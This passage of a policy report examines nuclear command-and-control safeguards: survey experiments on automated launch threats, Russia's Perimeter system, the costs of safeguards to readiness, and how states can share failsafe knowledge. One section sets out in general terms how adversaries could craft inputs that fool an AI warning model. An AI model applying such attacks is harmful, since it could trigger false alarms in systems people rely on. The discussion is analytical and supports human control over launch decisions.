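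### Automated threats in British surveys

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether such a system would make a threat more effective. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, President Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

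In one version, Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support an attack.

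The first study surveyed 800 members of the public, about 400 of whom read each version, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier draft of the paper. Its text stated explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the later studies because they worried it might exaggerate the effect. The third study surveyed Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few, each MP read both versions, in random order.

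| Participants | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Attitude to a NATO attack | Expected chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference | Higher with automation |
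| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both cases | Support 9 points lower with automation | No statistically significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to government policy and the hardest to explain. Automation made them less willing to fight, although they did not think it made a Russian nuclear strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

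The effects were modest. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants still supported crossing Putin's red line. All three studies used the same scenario, and the MPs read both versions, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing. More importantly, the researchers told participants as fact that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince rivals who suspected a bluff, and do so without revealing the computer code. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the August article that presented the findings to a wider audience, argues that even an uncertain threat could work if rivals took the possibility seriously.

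The experiments do not show that poor safeguards in general help a state to coerce others. Schelling's black box might go off at any time, whereas the Russian system in the survey was supposed to fire only if NATO crossed a stated line. The Russian system's main purpose was to make retaliation certain. The public expected more accidents, which may have added to their fear, but the MPs became more cautious without expecting more accidents.

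The researchers had also expected automation to provoke a stronger political reaction. In the first study, it did not significantly increase participants' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending, perhaps because both nuclear threats had already alarmed them. Leaders still have a strong reason to avoid automation, even if these results alone might make it tempting. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, they want to keep control over escalation and dislike limiting their own options.

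In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral agreement against automated launch that each state would also write into its own law. They accept that verifying it might be impossible. But verification may matter less for the kind of threat they studied. A state cannot frighten its rivals with an automated system they have never heard of, so it would have to announce that it had broken the agreement, or pretend that it had. A system built only to guarantee retaliation could stay secret, so the agreement would do less to prevent it.

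### Do safer weapons invite bolder conduct?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. By this argument, leaders who trust their nuclear safeguards will put forces on alert more readily, disperse weapons more widely or stay longer in a crisis. A norm of failsafe design could then make each weapon safer without making war less likely.

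The history of "failsafe" gives this argument some support, since the turn-back rule of 1958 made the U.S. Air Force more willing to launch its bombers. Fear of accidents has also restrained governments at times, as when the Thule crash ended the American round-the-clock flights. The British surveys also support the argument, since some participants became less willing to fight when they read about a more frightening Russian system.

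If a safeguard makes a state bolder, the extra crises it enters could cancel the safeguard's benefit. Suppose each crisis carries a 0.2 per cent chance of accidental war, and a safeguard halves that chance. If accidents were the only danger, the state would have to enter twice as many crises to return to the original risk. But suppose each crisis also carries a 0.2 per cent chance of deliberate war, which the safeguard does not affect. The total risk per crisis then falls only from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, and a third more crises would cancel the gain.

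Nobody knows whether safeguards change behaviour much. Some may well make leaders more cautious, as Schelling expected of forces that could survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* tentatively applies the same reasoning to AI, suggesting that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they could retaliate after an attack.

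Fear of an accident is also an unreliable way to keep the peace, because it restrains defenders as well as aggressors. In the British surveys, the people who became more cautious were deciding whether to help a country that Russia had invaded. If both sides fear an accident, the side more willing to risk one has the advantage, so leaving weapons unsafe to discourage risk-taking could help the government most willing to take risks.

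The moral-hazard argument is much stronger for some safeguards than for others. A stronglink inside a warhead is unlikely to make a leader take more risks in a crisis. A system meant to recall bombers, destroy missiles in flight or reliably identify false alarms is more likely to do so, because it directly affects how dangerous a decision seems. AI warning software belongs in this group. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how people often trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, and warns that real improvements can also cause overconfidence.

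A failsafe review could test whether a warning system works and also compare alert levels, war plans and the time allowed for a decision before and after the system was introduced. If commanders had used better warning to justify a shorter deadline, reviewers could recommend restoring the old deadline.

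## Would stricter safeguards weaken deterrence or entrench nuclear weapons?

A longer deadline gives a leader more time to discover a false alarm, but commanders may object that an attack could destroy their weapons or cut their communications before the deadline expires. They could also object to many other safeguards, because a lock or extra check that prevents wrongful use may also delay or block a lawful order. Disarmament campaigners worry instead that governments will find safer nuclear weapons easier to justify and keep.

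### Little time and few weapons

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a 1992 interview in which General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave an American interviewer timings for launching missiles before an incoming attack landed. He said Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. The order then took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles took 60 seconds to get ready.

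This left just under 13 minutes for the decision. Korobushin thought that was plenty, even if the leaders took more than 10 minutes to decide. But in that case, an additional three-minute check would have used up the rest. A missile fired from much closer would have left even less time. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official who joined the interview, recalled the alarm over American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which he thought could only be aimed at the leadership in Moscow.

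Safeguards can also be riskier for a state with few weapons. Suppose, hypothetically, that a surprise attack destroys 98 per cent of a state's arsenal, and that a coded lock has a 10 per cent chance of stopping each remaining weapon from firing when it should. A state that started with 1,500 weapons would have 30 left and could expect to fire 27, while a state that started with 50 would have one left and a 10 per cent chance of being unable to retaliate.

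But some extra checks do not reduce readiness. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), three Russian officials have briefcases that can send permission to use nuclear weapons: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Command posts need the code from at least two of them. Suppose that in a crisis each official has a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach and a 1 per cent chance of sending the code wrongly, and that these chances are independent.

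| Codes required | Chance that a lawful order fails | Chance that a wrongful order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| From one official | 10% | 1% |
| From both of two officials | 19% | 0.01% |
| From any two of three officials | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| From all three officials | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring any two of three officials' codes protects against a traitor or a broken link better than relying on one official, because no official can launch alone and two can still launch if the third is cut off. The rule protects much less well against events that affect all three at once, such as a strike on Moscow that could kill them or a false warning that could mislead them into a mistaken launch.

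### Delegating the decision in advance

A state that fears a strike on its leaders can authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances, a practice called pre-delegation. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes an American version in which military commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Variants existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair presumed they were still in force in 1993 and wanted the president to revoke them.

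Having permission to fire a nuclear weapon is different from being physically able to fire it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, notes that a British missile submarine carries all the information its crew needs to launch. Narang argues that every nuclear-armed state eventually gives physical control to the people who have the weapons, differing mainly in when, which means that a coded lock only delays the handover.

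Narang hypothesises that Pakistan and North Korea would hand over control early in a crisis. Pakistan stores its weapons under tight central control in peacetime. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan might assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and move them towards the front, with few physical barriers to stop their crews from firing. Waiting would be risky because India might attack Pakistan's communications first. North Korea's communications may be even weaker. Narang mentions rumours that it once relied on its mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam at the start of a crisis.

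Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, sees three dangers in such a sudden change. Rivals may mistake it for preparation for an attack, military officers gain influence over political decisions, and the change happens when information is becoming unreliable. Arceneaux puts Russia in the same category as North Korea and expects Russia to remove its coded locks as it mobilises. A failsafe review that looked only at peacetime arrangements could therefore approve locks that nobody would use in a crisis.

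Military need is only one influence on these choices. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux, 2021) considers three influences in India, Pakistan and Britain: a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces, threats to the government at home, and the independence of the armed forces. A ruler who fears a coup may welcome a lock that the generals dislike. When a government says that a safeguard would weaken deterrence, the claim may reflect a dispute with its own army rather than a military need.

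A shared rule against all advance delegation of launch authority would probably fail. States with weak communications would see it as an invitation to attack their leaders, and outsiders couldn't verify compliance. A rule that a person must decide whether to launch would be easier to accept, because if the leaders were dead, that person could be a submarine captain or a general.

### How Perimeter works

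In the 1970s Soviet engineers began designing a system that combined delegation with automation. Its name is Perimeter, but it is better known as the Dead Hand. Blair's account rests on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio bunker part of the code that unlocks the missiles. This switches the system on.
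2. Instruments register whether the bunker has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment composes a launch order. A small team carries out some mechanical procedures.
4. A buried antenna transmits the order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
5. The rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, send launch signals directly to the nuclear missiles. The missiles' own crews need do nothing.

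The Soviet military tested the last steps on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both rockets but did not at first recognise what the test was for.

Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker decide. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that duty officers had a checklist of three conditions, and that Soviet planners had considered full automation but dropped it as too risky. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had visited the bunkers, also describes a handful of officers who might have to make the decision. But Korobushin said that the system would launch every remaining missile after sensing light, radioactivity and a pressure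 wave, with "no need for anyone to push a button".

Viktor Surikov, whose team designed the automatic trigger, contradicted Korobushin nine months later. In the interview published by Hines and colleagues, Surikov said that senior officials had approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov's account is more convincing because he was admitting that the military had turned down his own work, and because Hoffman's history also reports that people kept the final decision. But both interview records come from notes rather than tapes, and Korobushin's claim cannot be ruled out.

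There is even less evidence about the system today. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. According to Ryabikhin, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a later Russian news agency report that engineers had modernised it. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that its central component uses AI. Russia has not published the system's technical characteristics, so outsiders do not know whether a person still has to approve a launch.

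Perimeter may have had a safety benefit. Gizmodo, summarising an investigation by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, says Perimeter was meant to calm "hotheads" in the Soviet military by assuring them they could retaliate even after an attack. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait. This purpose would also explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret. Yarynich thought the secrecy was foolish because a secret system cannot deter an enemy.

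Perimeter seems to have provided only limited reassurance. Surikov said that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack. Even after the reported modernisation, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States deployed missiles in Europe. Neither position would make much sense if Perimeter had removed the fear of losing the ability to retaliate.

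### The case for an American counterpart

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, called in 2019 for the United States to consider an automated system of its own. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave the president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. They said an AI system could act within that time by carrying out responses chosen in advance. In March 2024 War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, published their article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

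Press (2019) warns in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that states with vulnerable command systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals. An enemy may also be more tempted to attack if it believes that one strike could stop the president from giving orders.

However, automation is a poor answer for the United States, which has missile submarines that can survive a first strike. These submarines do not have to fire within minutes, so the main task is to keep some lawful authority alive and in contact with them. The United States has used people for this before, as Blair's account of delegation shows. A machine that fired before enemy missiles landed would also have to act on warning data alone, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly waits for nuclear explosions. Such a machine could therefore start a nuclear war because of a false alarm, which is harder to imagine with Perimeter.

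American policy also weighs against building an automated system. In the defence act for 2025, quoted by Hays, Congress stated that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later Congress could change this statement of policy, but an American government that built such a system would have to abandon both the principle and the military's promise to keep a human in the loop.

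### Which safeguards cost readiness?

The military objection is much stronger for some safeguards than for others.

| Safeguard | Effect on a lawful order | Where the cost is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stronglinks and weaklinks inside a warhead | Almost none | States that would have to rebuild old warheads |
| No connection between warning software and launch equipment | Very small if people already send the orders | States planning to launch within minutes |
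| Waiting for a second kind of sensor | A delay of minutes | States close to their enemies or without satellites |
| Coded locks | None if the code arrives, but complete failure if it does not | Submarines and states with weak communications |
| Storing warheads apart from missiles | A delay of hours or more | States that fear a surprise attack |
| No advance delegation | Possibly no retaliation if the leaders die | States with centralised command systems |

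A check also takes up less of a leader's decision time if people can make it while the warning is on its way. Russia's early-warning system was going to include a visual channel for operators to assess the evidence. Ryabikhin reports that the designers later removed it, arguing that experts had written and tested the software, while operators had less training and might be swayed by emotion. The system now raises the threat level automatically. An operator can still argue on a separate channel that the warning is an error. This check takes no time away from the leader, but its value depends on whether anyone listens to the operator.

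Weapons that can survive an attack make most of these delays easier to tolerate, as Schelling argued, but they do not remove the need for delegation. A submarine is hard to find but also hard to reach by radio, and its missiles are useless if no valid order can arrive, so the command system has to survive as well. The Moscow Times (2020) reported on Russian efforts to ensure this with a hardened command post, which protects the leaders' ability to decide without delegating more of the decision to a machine.

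China is the best example of a state that has accepted the risk of waiting. Narang and Arceneaux both think it would give up central control late, possibly after a nuclear attack on its territory. China may be moving away from this approach. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, quotes a Chinese white paper of November 2025 that calls for survivable forces but also for "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". If China used its new warning system to prepare for a quick launch, its leaders would face a deadline they have so far avoided.

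Better protection can also alarm other states. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* observes that rivals tend to assume the worst about efforts to make nuclear forces more survivable. A programme aimed at one rival can provoke another. For example, if the United States made its missiles harder to destroy because of China, Russia might worry too. Small states may be unable to afford such protection, so survivable forces reduce the conflict between readiness and safety much more for rich states than for North Korea or Pakistan.

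### Do safeguards make nuclear weapons respectable?

The NPT obliges its members to pursue nuclear disarmament, and many states without nuclear weapons believe the P5 are ignoring this duty. At the treaty's review conference in April and May 2026, members and signatories of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons said that nuclear deterrence carries "significant, even potentially existential risks to humanity". *NPT News in Review* (2026), published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, quotes this statement and Brazil's argument that governments should not wait for a better political climate before they disarm.

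In an editorial in the same issue, the campaigner Ray Acheson criticises China for calling itself responsible while it expands its arsenal. A failsafe norm could give all nuclear-armed states another way to claim they are responsible. A government could announce a successful review, describe its weapons as safe and continue to build more of them.

However, Acheson does not discuss failsafe design, and the editorial welcomes "concrete suggestions for reducing nuclear risks" from states without nuclear weapons. The academic critics Pelopidas and Egeland make a similar distinction. In *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (2024), they object to risk reduction as a general framework for diplomacy, but they explain in OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* that they do not object to specific diplomatic measures. Their criticism therefore applies to a government that presents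 a failsafe review as its answer to the nuclear problem, but not necessarily to the review itself.

Supporters accept part of the criticism. Berghofer calls the fear that risk reduction will replace disarmament "not unfounded", but argues that governments should pursue both and explain how they keep their arsenals safe in the meantime. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that supports disarmament, has asked the nuclear-weapon states to review their failsafe mechanisms regularly, so its members evidently do not see such reviews as a concession to deterrence.

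Yet Berghofer also argues that greater openness about safeguards would strengthen the legitimacy of British and French nuclear policy at home, and suggests making this openness part of a British campaign to promote the nuclear deterrent. The campaigners' suspicion is therefore reasonable, since safety information that helps a parliament hold a government to account can also help that government win support for new weapons.

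History does not show that safety work replaces disarmament. The first American failsafe review, in 1990–92, coincided with some of the deepest cuts the United States has made to its nuclear arsenal, and the second with a large modernisation programme. Relations with Moscow probably influenced both the cuts and the modernisation far more than the reviews did. It is still plausible that safety work could replace disarmament, because a review demands much less of a government than giving up weapons, and a government under pressure could offer a review instead. According to the European Leadership Network, NPT members tend to agree that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, but they do not always act accordingly.

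Supporters could make this substitution harder by asking governments not to count failsafe reviews as progress on disarmament. They could also write rules about human decisions and regular reviews rather than new hardware, because requiring the latest safety devices in every warhead would give weapons laboratories a reason to design new warheads.

### Including states without recognising them

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel cannot meet this definition. A joint statement on safeguards would not change their legal status, but it could give them political recognition. If the P5 signed one with North Korea, other governments might conclude that a state can leave the treaty, build a bomb and eventually gain acceptance.

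The experts at the 2025 Beijing meeting had this worry even about unofficial contacts, according to NTI. Israel poses the opposite problem, because it might refuse to join any agreement that described it as having nuclear weapons.

Leaving these states out would avoid the diplomatic problem but greatly weaken the norm. If Narang is right, Pakistan and North Korea are among the states most likely to loosen control early in a crisis. In an interview that Shellenberger summarises in *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Narang argued that the United States has an interest in helping even its adversaries improve their command and control.

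Careful wording could help. A 2022 working paper by the United States, Britain and France, quoted by Berghofer, calls for dialogue among "States possessing nuclear weapons", which acknowledges possession without using the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon State". Governments could go further by making separate declarations on different dates instead of signing a joint one, and the P5 could state that these declarations do not affect any state's status under the NPT. North Korea would no doubt still present its declaration as proof of acceptance, but it already calls itself a nuclear-weapon state without that acceptance. Israel could privately adopt the same practice, though other states could not then count it as a participant.

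### What a minimal norm could keep

The military objections together rule out a detailed standard that obliges all nine nuclear-armed states to put coded locks on every weapon, store warheads separately, forbid delegation and wait a fixed time before responding. Each measure may suit some arsenals, but at least one nuclear-armed state has a serious reason to reject it. States confident that they could retaliate after an attack might still accept a rule to wait until two kinds of sensor detect an attack.

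These objections apply much less to a regular failsafe review, because reviewers do not slow down an order. They can also look for faults that would block a lawful order, as the first American review did, which gives even a commander who cares only about readiness some reason to support a review. To be useful, the review would have to cover crisis arrangements, including who may fire if the leaders are dead and which locks the state plans to remove.

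A ban on automated launch is compatible with delegation, but it needs precise wording. If switching on a system like Perimeter counted as human control, a machine could carry out every later step, including the launch. A better rule would require that, after the system has reported an attack, a person who is free to refuse must approve the launch. If Surikov and Hoffman are right, Perimeter met this condition in the 1980s, and Russia might be able to accept the rule without dismantling Perimeter. If Korobushin is right, Russia would have to add a human decision to the system or stay outside the norm.

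## Can states share safety knowledge without revealing weaknesses?

Russia could settle the dispute over Perimeter only by explaining how the system works, which might help an enemy defeat it. A failsafe review poses the same problem on a larger scale. At the March 2025 meeting, according to NTI, Pakistani experts described a tension among three principles of a successful review: secrecy, vulnerability and transparency. Reviewers have to find weaknesses and keep them secret, yet their government may want to show other states that the review took place.

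### Three aims that conflict

A thorough review collects in one report weaknesses that were previously known only to staff at separate laboratories, bases and command posts. A spy would probably learn more from that report than from any single document the reviewers had read. A government can reduce this risk by letting each reviewer see only part of the system, but the reviewers may then miss faults that arise between institutions.

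Sharing findings could also weaken the search for faults, because officials who expect a rival to read their report have a reason to look less hard or write more vaguely. The Pakistani experts worried that other states might exploit a weakness instead of helping to remove it. An enemy could exploit some faults immediately, while repairs might take years.

But if everything stays secret, an honest review looks the same as a sham. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government reviews its safeguards honestly. An honest government always announces its review, and a dishonest one announces a sham review 80 per cent of the time, because an announcement costs almost nothing. After hearing the announcement, the rival should put the chance of an honest review at:

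0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 per cent.

Now suppose that governments also have to name the reviewers, describe their methods and make a visible change to training afterwards, and that only 20 per cent of dishonest governments would go to this trouble. The figure rises to 83 per cent, although nobody has disclosed a fault. An announcement is therefore more convincing if it is hard to fake, even if it contains no secrets.

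A government can also reveal weaknesses through what it leaves out. If it published its good results and withheld the bad ones, an enemy would know where to look. It could avoid this by deciding before the review began which kinds of information to publish.

### Why AI makes disclosure riskier

Engineers can design a coded lock that nobody can open without the code, even if they know everything else about it. A government can therefore explain how the lock works without making it much easier to break. A machine-learning model has no code that its owner can keep secret while revealing the rest. An attacker with a copy of a warning model could privately test millions of signals to find a false one that the model would classify as an attack, or a way to make a real attack look harmless to it.

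Even without a copy of the model, an attacker who knew what data it was trained on could train a similar one. Inputs that fool one model often fool others with similar training. If the data included few launches seen through thick cloud, for example, the attacker would know to try those conditions first.

A leaked weakness in a model could remain useful to an enemy for a long time. Officers can replace a stolen code quickly, but engineers may need months to retrain a model and repeat its tests, and retraining may not fix the fault.

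Safety advice on AI can also improve a rival's weapons. A technique that helps a warning model handle unusual data might also help a missile recognise its target, whereas a permissive action link (PAL) does not make a bomb more powerful or accurate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns of this problem for AI in general, and suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China rather than technical matters.

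### Locks for the Soviet Union and France

RAND cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, as a precedent for making a competitor safer. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech explaining the purpose of the new American locks but not how to build them. The United States could share this much without a treaty or any Soviet promise in return. There is little public evidence of what Soviet engineers did with the idea.

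The French case is much better documented, but only from the American side, because French archives on the subject are closed. France broke off nuclear safety talks with the United States in the 1960s and asked to resume them in 1970. Laird recalled in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that Nixon had authorised a dialogue that year. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents, dates the formal decision to March 1971. The talks began in June 1972, after officials had won over the congressional committee on atomic energy.

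In talks with the French, American negotiators had instructions not to disclose weapon designs or classified details of safety and storage. They could explain the principles of PALs but not the details, though one document suggests that a loophole would allow them to share some classified safety information. The Americans also hoped to learn more about the French arsenal. The two sides had agreed not to tell third parties about the talks, but the Americans kept the British informed anyway.

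The French also wanted "negative guidance", in which American officials would tell them when their ideas were wrong. This guidance concerned warhead design and was separate from the safety talks. The French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for it in 1973 for a warhead's trigger. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011) compares it to a game of twenty questions and says it is unclear when the Americans began providing it. In 1975 an American official told the French that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. Safety cooperation continued, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* mentions a meeting that July on nuclear safety and underground testing.

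Through negative guidance, in which one state answers another's yes-or-no questions about a design, a state can reveal a great deal without handing over a document. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can identify one design among about a million. A government that answered enough apparently harmless questions about its failsafe review could reveal a weakness in the same way.

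### Help for Russia, refusal for China

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials feared that thieves might get hold of Russian warheads or nuclear material. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* how the American laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States also supplied equipment such as armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit. A 1994 agreement allowed the two countries to exchange unclassified technical information on warhead safety and security, but not weapon designs. Much of this help protected warheads from the outside, so the Russians could use it without revealing what the warheads contained.

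China had asked for help a decade earlier. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought back a request for PAL technology. Energy Department officials refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

The officials' legal argument looks weak. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. A lock is not a weapon, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear-weapon state, although China did not join until 1992. The treaty is a more serious obstacle to helping India and Pakistan, which it does not count as nuclear-weapon states.

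By 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos had concluded that China relied on strict procedures to keep its weapons safe. Chinese designers had apparently not made them one-point safe or used insensitive explosive. Hecker recommended cooperation on weapon safety, which particularly interested his Chinese hosts, but most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the initial programme to nonproliferation and safeguards for nuclear material, so the United States again offered no help with PALs. Even this narrower programme collapsed after a congressional committee reported in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs.

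China also took a risk by opening its sites. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 were associated with intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. Exchanges about safety helped the Americans identify apparent weaknesses in Chinese warheads, which Hecker made public in 2026. By then the information was at least partly out of date, because China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosive in a July 1996 test.

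Some contact between experts continues. NTI (2026) reports that it met Chinese specialists near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, although rivalry between the US and Chinese governments had derailed official engagement on the subject.

### Pakistan's red lines

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States reportedly offered to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons*, the help reportedly included best practices, technical measures against unauthorised or accidental use, and advice on guarding storage sites and checking personnel. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, confirmed in 2007 that the two countries had worked together on the weapons' security.

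Pakistan's Foreign Office described the cooperation more modestly, as "rudimentary training and ideas," in a statement published in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). It said Pakistan's red lines had always been clear. A Pakistani officer said in 2008 that one of those lines was American access to nuclear weapons facilities. Former military officials say Pakistan developed its PALs without American help. The public evidence does not show how much American advice influenced the devices.

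Pakistan had good reason to be careful. Press reports had described American plans to secure its weapons if the government lost control of them, and a visitor who came to improve the locks could also learn where the weapons were. A lock made abroad might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapon. General advice avoids this problem because the recipient can build and test its own lock. But the donor may never find out whether its advice worked. A former US intelligence official said there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent American funds, but still considered them "money well spent".

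### The American check on Britain

Britain gives the United States much closer access. According to NTI, British officials told the meeting in London in October 2024 that the United States independently reviews Britain's failsafe arrangements every year under the 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement. The agreement lets the two countries share nuclear secrets that they would not show most other allies.

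The review probably reveals less than a similar one would elsewhere. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles, so American specialists already know much about the system. An American who found a fault would also have good reason to help Britain correct it. India and Pakistan lack both the shared equipment and the trust.

Little else about the review is public. The officials did not say who carries it out or whether it covers the prime minister's response to a warning as well as the missiles and warheads. Britain's use of American equipment could also limit what reviewers notice, because an engineer who has overlooked a flaw in an American missile may overlook it in a British one. Because the government keeps details of British safeguards from Parliament, American reviewers almost certainly know more about them than most British legislators do.

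Other close partners could try a similar arrangement. Hecker saw several signs of cooperation between Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons institutes in the 1990s and later, but no signs of mutual safety reviews. An ally can find faults and keep them secret, but its review does little to reassure an enemy. Russia would be unlikely to accept an American assurance that British weapons were safe, or India a Chinese assurance about Pakistan's.

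### Why the 2022–24 review stayed secret

The United States has published parts of its 1990–92 review but none of its second one. According to NTI, the Biden administration feared that some governments might decide against holding a review if publication came to seem necessary for a successful one.

A government that has never discussed its nuclear safeguards in public might accept a secret review but refuse to publish even a summary. Such governments may have the most to gain from a review, because few outsiders can point out their mistakes.

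The evidence for the argument is weak, however. No other state is known to have followed the American example in the thirty years after the first review, but nothing suggests that its partial publication was the reason. No other nuclear-armed state has announced a comparable review since the second one ended in 2024, though two years is too short to judge whether secrecy will eventually make governments more willing to conduct one.

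Secrecy also has drawbacks. NTI's account of the May 2026 meeting calls the continued classification of the findings and their implementation "in other ways a missed opportunity". American advocates cannot show that the review led to any improvement. Other governments cannot see how the reviewers examined AI, and those methods would be useful even if the conclusions about particular systems were out of date. The Pakistani experts also have no American example of how to prove that a review took place.

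The administration could have published the method and kept the findings secret. A short report could have listed the reviewers' qualifications, the subjects they covered, the questions they asked about AI and the protection they gave to staff who reported faults. It could also have stated that other countries were free to publish nothing. Such a report might have created some pressure to publish, but much less than a list of weaknesses and repairs would have. The administration's argument is convincing for the findings but not for the method, which a later administration could still publish.

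Some knowledge of the reviews is already reaching other countries privately. NTI (2025) reports that participants in an October 2025 workshop in Beijing shared reflections on both American reviews. The American delegation included James Ellis, a retired admiral who once commanded US nuclear forces. At such meetings, participants can explain how to run a review without setting a public precedent, but only to the people invited.

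### What is safe to share

The risk of sharing depends mainly on whether the information would help someone defeat a safeguard that is still in use.

| Knowledge | What a rival could do with it | Sensible practice |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, such as requiring two people or two kinds of sensor | Copy them | Publish |
| Rules for choosing reviewers and protecting staff who report faults | Copy them | Publish |
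| Past accidents and false alarms | Learn how the forces reacted | Publish after repairs, without details of current procedures |
| Test methods | Repeat the tests | Share, but keep some test cases private |
| Detailed test results | Learn which conditions confuse a system | Keep secret |
| System architectures, models and training data | Search for inputs that cause errors | Keep secret |
| Current faults | Exploit them before anyone repairs them | Keep secret, with rare exceptions |

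States could discuss a type of weakness without saying where they had found it. American experts at the March 2025 meeting suggested that many nuclear-armed states probably face a risk of cyber interference, and that recognising this could encourage an agreement not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear systems. A government could support such an agreement without admitting that any of its own computers were vulnerable.

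A fault in widely used software is harder to handle. If American reviewers found one in a program that Russia also used for nuclear warning, keeping quiet could leave both countries exposed. Telling Russia could reveal that the United States used the program too. The reviewers could instead report the fault to the developer as an ordinary security problem, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Everyone who installed the developer's fix would benefit, but attackers could study the fix and target systems that lacked it.

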